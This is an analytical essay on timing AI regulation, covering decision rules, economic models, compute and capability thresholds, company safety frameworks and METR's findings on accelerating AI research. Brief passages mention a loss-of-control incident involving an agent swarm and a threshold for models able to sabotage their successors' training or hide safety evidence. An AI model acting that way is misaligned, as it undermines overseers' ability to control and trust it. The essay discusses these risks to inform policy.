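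By late 2026 his prediction looked about half right. He expected the heads of major AI labs to keep dismissing the danger almost until the end, but several of them have asked for a slower pace. The White House now has a Super Intelligence Force, so nobody in Washington needs to feel foolish about mentioning superintelligence. People still disagree about the risks, however. Amodei calls the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", while Sacks and Huang think the fears are overblown. Disagreement and commercial interest now seem to hold governments back more than embarrassment does. An alarm that only made it respectable to worry would not remove either obstacle, and even a serious accident might not.

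### A simple rule

Suppose a government can either adopt a protective policy now, at a cost C that includes any benefits people lose because AI arrives more slowly, or set a trigger and adopt the same policy when it fires. The danger that the policy guards against is real with probability p. If it isn't real, the trigger never fires and the government incurs no cost by waiting. If the danger is real, the trigger fires in time with probability 1 − m, and the government incurs C after all. With probability m it fires too late, and society suffers a loss L.

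The expected cost of waiting is therefore

p(1 − m)C + pmL

Acting now is better when C is smaller than this, which means that

L/C > (1 − p(1 − m)) / (pm)

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and a 30% chance that the trigger fires too late, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.07) / 0.03 = 31. The government should act now if the loss would be more than 31 times the cost of preventing it. The table gives this minimum ratio for other probabilities.

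| Chance that the danger is real (p) | m = 1% | m = 10% | m = 30% | m = 50% | m = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,901 | 991 | 331 | 199 | 100 |
| 10% | 901 | 91 | 31 | 19 | 10 |
| 50% | 101 | 11 | 4.3 | 3 | 2 |

Whether a government should act now depends heavily on the quality of its trigger. At p = 10%, a government with a nearly perfect trigger should wait unless the loss is about 900 times the cost, whereas one whose trigger always fires too late should act once the loss is 10 times the cost. So two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can reasonably disagree about acting now if only one of them trusts the trigger.

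Cost matters just as much, so the right time to act depends on the form of control. With the ratio at 31, a testing programme that costs $10 billion is worth starting now if it prevents a loss of more than $310 billion. Amodei fears damage on that scale, hundreds of billions of dollars, from hijacked computers. A halt that cost $10 trillion would have to prevent a loss of $310 trillion, more than two years of everything the world produces. Human extinction would presumably count as a larger loss than that, but counting it this way would justify almost any precaution, including absurd ones against very unlikely dangers. The rule is of little use for extinction risks until somebody specifies how much weight a small chance of extinction should get.

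All this assumes that acting early prevents the loss. If the policy works only half the time, no matter when the government adopts it, the ratio doubles from 31 to 62. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that an early policy may also fail more often than a later one, because policymakers know less when they write it. Suppose the early policy works 70% of the time and a timely later one always works. The early policy then fails in 30% of the cases where the danger is real, which is as often as the trigger fires too late. Acting early no longer reduces the chance of disaster and still costs more, so waiting is better however large the loss.

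Acting later may also cost more, because by then businesses will depend on the technology. But even if it cost three times as much, the ratio would fall only from 31 to about 26. The strongest reason to act early is that a government that waits may lose the chance to act at all.

### What economists have calculated

In the simple rule, nobody learns anything until the trigger fires. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns gradually. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, the industries using the new technology suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one will happen.

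In the numerical example, people initially think there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the disaster happened, half of the affected industries would be unable to stop using the new technology, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

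In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The second is that society loses little by waiting. The model discounts future benefits by 4% a year, so when the technology grows by 3.8% a year, its benefits in the distant future are worth nearly as much as today's, and giving up the first year sacrifices only about 0.2% of the total. In return, society avoids a disaster that it could not undo. Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry or, if that is impractical, a temporary ban on the new technology in the industries where it could do the most harm.

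The figures of 40 and 60 years are sensitive to the small gap between growth and discounting, and the model stops working if growth exceeds 4%. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. People in the model also learn just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Most importantly, the model is about adoption, and a hospital that waits 40 years to use AI does not slow down a lab training the next AI system. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of power grids for a while more than it supports controlling AI developers.

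*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. It assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. In the model, society should keep using AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start using AI.

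In a second version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth isn't worth much risk, because they soon have everything they want. Longer life is worth far more to them. They would reject a 10% chance of extinction if AI only made them rich, but accept it if AI also doubled their life expectancy to 200 years. Jones says he made up the annual risks for illustration. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, which is the option that matters most to a government deciding when to act.

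*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes that possibility and takes the argument about health much further. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book helped make superintelligence a public concern, counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. Waiting can be better when safety improves with time, but the best delay is usually less than ten years. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

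Bostrom's conclusions depend almost entirely on whose interests he counts. Someone who also cares about future generations would lose far more in an extinction and should be willing to wait longer. The 1,400-year figure also depends on superintelligence actually delivering the medicine. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's point about the dying is still fair, because a government that considers only the dangers of AI will wait too long.

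Spending money on safety is much easier to justify than delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over a decade and spending could halve that risk, he calculates that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on doing so, even if they care nothing about future generations. Spending at least 1% is justified in most of his scenarios, except where the risk is very low and safety spending achieves little.

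### How to wait

More recent models address how a government should slow a technology down while still learning about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning by doing (scaling the technology up to see what happens) and learning by waiting. Scaling up may be irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others. If it moves as fast as the cap allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later. In practice, regulators would need to be able to observe how far a company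 had scaled up and impose a penalty it could not ignore.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after harm often works better than restrictions beforehand, since courts know what happened. This supports Sacks's case for liability, though it too applies only to harms that a company can pay for.

Whether a pause should come early or late depends on what people do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single lab on its way from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose the lab first spends a year only on safety research, then develops AI on its original schedule while putting all its spare computing power into safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if the research is only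 69% as productive as in Gan's main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

Even if the safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the very beginning lowers the risk by almost five percentage points. The lab has only a relatively weak model during the pause, and its computing power keeps growing, so it later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. But a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because a dangerous model is already running during the wait. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause later, unless stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Amodei believes they have. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan's numbers come from forecasters' judgements, so they are more useful for showing how these factors interact than for making predictions.

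### Eighteen months is a long time

Any plan to wait also depends on how fast AI improves. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure, using the times experts took on a large set of tasks. In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

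Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. At METR's pace, models' time horizons would double five times in that period, so a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If legislators set the threshold at one 40-hour working week, models would cross it in about two months.

The trend may not hold. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x Year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still almost exactly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* adds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and may not extend to other work. METR does see progress on tasks that are hard to score, and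 separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Even at the pre-2024 rate of about threefold a year, time horizons would grow fivefold during the delay before the law took effect. Officials would then be enforcing rules on models very different from the ones legislators had in mind, though none of these figures measures danger directly.

Forecasts from inside the industry are similarly short. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's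 AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, and Irving's nonprofit needs people to take superintelligence seriously, but all three know the technology better than almost anyone. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act on the day Legg spoke, most of it would have come into force in May 2028, nearly five months after his forecast period ended.

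### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a method meant to avoid both mistakes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) A developer or a government decides in advance that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, its development or release must wait until certain protections are in place. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get this help from it.

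Such a commitment is attractive because its restrictions impose little burden until the ability appears. Someone who thinks it never will can accept the commitment because they expect the restrictions never to apply, and someone who thinks it is months away gets a promise of action. A commitment could also partly serve as Yudkowsky's missing alarm. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. A trigger written into law could likewise make it clear to everyone that it was time to act, even if experts still disagreed about the evidence. In the simple rule, this lowers m without incurring C today.

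But a trigger has to fire well before the danger arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours. If the government needs six months to respond, the time horizon will grow about threefold in that time, so the government must set the trigger near 315 hours. If it needs 18 months, it must set the trigger near 31 hours, barely above what METR has already measured. A slow government therefore has to act almost at once, even if it wants to wait. It can gain time by preparing, as Winter and Bullock recommend, or by requiring a waiting period between models. A lower trigger also means more false alarms, so committing to act on it has a larger downside.

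Testing is becoming harder too. To leave a model unrestricted, someone must show that it is still below the threshold, and that requires a test the model fails. *We're Actually Running Out of Benchmarks to Upper Bound AI* estimates that having two human experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Paying the experts alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. A government can afford that, but at the rate of progress METR has measured, models would soon be able to do the tasks.

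Commitments also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Legislators can write a rule about biological weapons because the danger is already known, but they are less likely to have written one in advance for a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident. A broad clause about "other serious risks" would cover such a case, but people would then have to argue about whether it applied when the danger arose, which the commitment was supposed to avoid.

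The promise may also be broken once a model crosses the threshold. That model is probably the most valuable one its developer has ever built, and the protections it needs may not exist yet, so keeping the promise could mean halting for an unknown length of time while competitors catch up. A commitment that costs nothing for years and then suddenly costs billions gives the company, and perhaps the government, a strong reason to decide that the threshold was in the wrong place. The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose avoids this problem in theory, because the regulator would choose it again at every step.

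## Triggers based on computing power and company size

To act before a danger arrives, officials need a trigger based on something they can measure early. They can estimate training compute earlier than almost any other indicator, because a developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before the model exists. Training compute is also expensive, so a rule based on it doesn't affect most companies. And people can count operations without agreeing on what makes a model intelligent or dangerous.

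California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A test of a model's abilities does badly on the first point, because there is nothing to test until training is under way.

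### Counting the operations

For a language model, training compute is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 with the same model, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many recent ones do, only those weights count. Developers also have to add the computation from later stages of training.

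Someone who doesn't know the model's size can estimate the total number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A cluster of 50,000 such chips would finish in two months. At the same prices, 10^25 operations cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

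### What the thresholds set off

| Rule | Training compute | Company's yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Any | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large developers | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
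| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | 10^26 | $500 million or more | Also publish a framework, send risk summaries, register with the state and help pay for the regulator |
| US executive order of 2023 (repealed) | 10^26 | Any | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |

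Crossing one of these thresholds mostly requires a developer to disclose, test and report. It doesn't by itself stop a model's training or release. The EU threshold creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power if it judges the model to be as dangerous. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had no revenue test.

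New York's original rule was more elaborate. The New York State Senate's bill text defined a frontier model as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, or one copied from a frontier model. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the copying had to cost more than $5 million, and a "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that a March 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives only the 10^26 operations threshold in its definition of a frontier model. New York's rule is now easier for companies to follow because it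 matches California's, but it no longer protects against copying.

### The same ability for less computation

Training compute measures how much computation goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. To measure how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much ability extra computation adds from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single method at several sizes. They attributed any improvement that computation could not explain to better methods. They found that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that.

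This estimate is very uncertain. The three families gave results ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, and the Llama 3.1 models alone pointed to about twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the figure rose to about ninefold. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gave a much higher estimate, but a commenter objected that it depended on models like Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations and shows how long it takes for an equally capable one to fall below the EU's threshold.

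| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | Months until under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 |

Small developers may not benefit this quickly. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. But even a fourfold yearly gain would make a fixed threshold outdated within two years.

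This had already happened to the 10^26 threshold by December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. So SB 53's reporting duties apparently don't apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic is one of the companies legislators most obviously had in mind. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

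Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The threshold may not have been the only reason, since the law counts a loss of control as reportable only if somebody is hurt.

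Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Although that claim flatters Anthropic, the disclosure does not seem purely self-serving, because publishing the figure helps competitors and undermines a threshold that had exempted most of Anthropic's models.

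Kaplan's article is mainly about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would account for better training methods, at least in that stage, because loss measures what the computation achieved. The limit would miss everything the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers have the model practise tasks and reward successful attempts.

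### Up or down?

Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, even though better methods are a reason to lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Any threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power would have to cover a large number of models or be raised over time, as Epoch AI concluded from its own projections.

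David Sacks thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is already far too low. He said the leading models use about 100 times as much, roughly 10^27, and that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In October he had warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He may be right about the largest models, but Kaplan's statement, four days after Sacks's latest remarks, showed that a company can advance the frontier with less than a tenth of the computation Sacks gave for the leading models.

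Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to monitor the newest abilities, they could tie it to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of covered models manageable. If they are worried about a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, because that ability is just as dangerous when 200 companies can afford to build it. California has chosen the first purpose, with an annual review meant to keep the definition at the frontier, though its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might later need another law.

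### Computation that the count misses

A single total also treats all operations as equally useful. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, but the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original computation. A developer just below a threshold could therefore improve its model a great deal without crossing it.

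Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", creates a bigger gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. If a developer trained a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distilled it equally efficiently, the student would need only 6 × 10^24, which is below every threshold in the table of laws, and could do nearly everything the teacher can. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not be as good for a frontier model. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer may never have trained a large model.

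Legislators could also count the teacher model's computation, but then they would have to decide how to divide it among several student models. A similar question arises when one model writes training text for another. The EU counts the computation used to produce that text, but the 2023 US order did not. Neither approach fully covers newer methods in which models design practice tasks or grade each other's work.

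No training threshold covers what happens after training. A user can have the same model spend a hundred times as long on a problem, give it a web browser and programming tools, or run thousands of copies together. The Hugging Face incident involved a swarm of agents, and the number of operations used to train them is a poor guide to what a swarm can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds shouldn't be expected to measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to choose which models get closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, whose results then determine what protections a model needs. It also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures. Epoch AI largely agrees, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from developers that spend heavily on computation.

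This answers the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models, because a harmless model would only have to take a test. If the test cost $1 million, testing all 306 models in Kumar and Manning's highest forecast would cost about as much as two training runs of 10^26 operations at the prices above. But it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody tests them and so nobody finds out that the threshold was too high. Compute therefore works best as a filter if the threshold is low and the first duty is cheap, with expensive duties only for models that do badly on the test. SB 53 instead sets a high threshold and requires no outside test for the models that cross it.

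A low threshold is also harder to enforce, because a few thousand chips are much easier to hide than 50,000. backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures were bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov was less concerned. He calculated that if Fable needed 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10^26.

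### Regulating companies by what they spend

Governments could also regulate the company instead of the model. In June, Anthropic proposed rules for models above 10^25 operations whose developers either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. This addresses much of Sacks's objection, because a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would be exempt. The spending test also covers a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell, which would count as a small developer under California's revenue test.

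Spending is easier to audit than computation, and it doesn't become outdated in the same way. A leading developer that becomes six times as efficient will probably spend as much as before and train a stronger model. But the test doesn't measure danger. A retailer might spend $1 billion on AI that recommends shoes. Meanwhile, a company that earns $450 million and spends $900 million would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used.

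How a law combines the tests matters as much as the figures. Anthropic's proposal covers a model only if it is above the compute threshold and its developer is above a financial threshold, so the distilled student with 6 × 10^24 operations would not be covered even if Google or Anthropic had made it. A law could close this gap by covering every general-purpose model from a company that qualifies, including those it keeps for its own researchers. It would still miss a small company that distils or downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards, because neither the company's budget nor its computation would look unusual.

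## Triggers based on what models can do

A small company that distils a powerful model could escape a rule based on computation or budgets, but not one based on what the model can do. METR has advised the US government to prepare for both kinds of rule. Companies would report training runs above a certain scale, and would have to tighten their security once a model had certain abilities. But somebody has to measure those abilities, which is much harder than counting operations.

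### Building the trigger

Officials worried about biological weapons would begin with a specific threat, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree producing and releasing a known pathogen. They would then ask what currently stops that person. If the obstacle is practical laboratory skill, they would watch for models that can troubleshoot, which means explaining to a beginner why an experiment failed and what to try next.

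The next step is to choose a test. A simple one asks the model questions that specialists can answer but whose answers can't be found with a web search. A more realistic one compares beginners who have the model's help on a harmless laboratory task with beginners who have only the internet.

Setting the pass mark depends partly on statistics. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, and officials decide that a model is dangerous if it raises this to 20%. With 50 people in each group, they would expect 5 successes without the model and 10 with it, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. They would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company that releases a new model every few months will be tempted to rely on the questions instead.

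Finally, officials have to leave a safety margin, because users will probably get more out of a model than its testers did. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to each problem, without changing the model. Suppose a score of 60% on the biology questions would mean real danger. If better prompts and tools might add 15 points, and further training another 10 before the next test, officials should set the trigger at 35%.

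Choosing the margin is largely guesswork. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer". In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Some of its tests also left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that this posed minimal risk, a judgment that was more plausible for its 2024 models than it would be for current ones.

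### The companies' own thresholds

Company safety frameworks contain the most detailed capability triggers so far. They were also a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, as GovAI pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

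| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; at a higher level, a substitute for world-leading specialists | "High": helps a novice create a known threat. "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe harm |
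| Cyberattack | No threshold | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": breaks into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | "High": equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or replaces any Google team that works on improving AI |
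| Main duties | Safeguards, security and public risk reports | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Security and a safety case before release; for AI research, also before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, even though it held Mythos back because of its cyber skills. A company can evidently act without a trigger, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to. Anthropic also has a threshold that doesn't fit in the table, for AI systems with enough access and skill at subterfuge to commit irreversible sabotage. It expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train its successor and what evidence they see about its safety.

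Anthropic promises less at each threshold than it thinks safety requires. At the lower biological threshold, it promises filters against dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. At the higher one, it promises to extend these protections to more uses and to share its findings about the most worrying threats with policymakers. It thinks the industry should be able to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing or manipulating a model this capable, but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to that standard.

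According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

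This reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, but the example of two racing companies also predicts it. If a company may relax a trigger when its competitors are careless, the trigger is likely to fail when the race is fiercest. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

### Why AI research gets special attention

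Many people regard automated AI research as the point of no return because it could leave governments with too little time to respond to anything else. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could cross the biological and cyber thresholds soon afterwards.

Whether recursive self-improvement leads to runaway growth depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose one step in capability takes 12 months, and each later step of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so even an unlimited number of them would fit into 24 months. But if further improvements get harder to find as quickly as the models get better at finding them, every step still takes 12 months.

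Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. Experts disagree about both. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that at a workshop in July 2025, some saw automated AI research as a possible source of "major strategic surprise" while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The think tank IFP, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but thought that people understood much less about how much it would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

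Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. Its models could become capable of replacing all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

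Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling the pace is a more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

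Early evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic came mostly from the company, and some of it was weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

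METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

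METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. All of these figures are above one, so some acceleration seems likely, but a doubling is uncertain.

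The estimate also depends on data about unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with data on only the released models, a sceptic could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. A government that tested only released models could therefore miss the acceleration.

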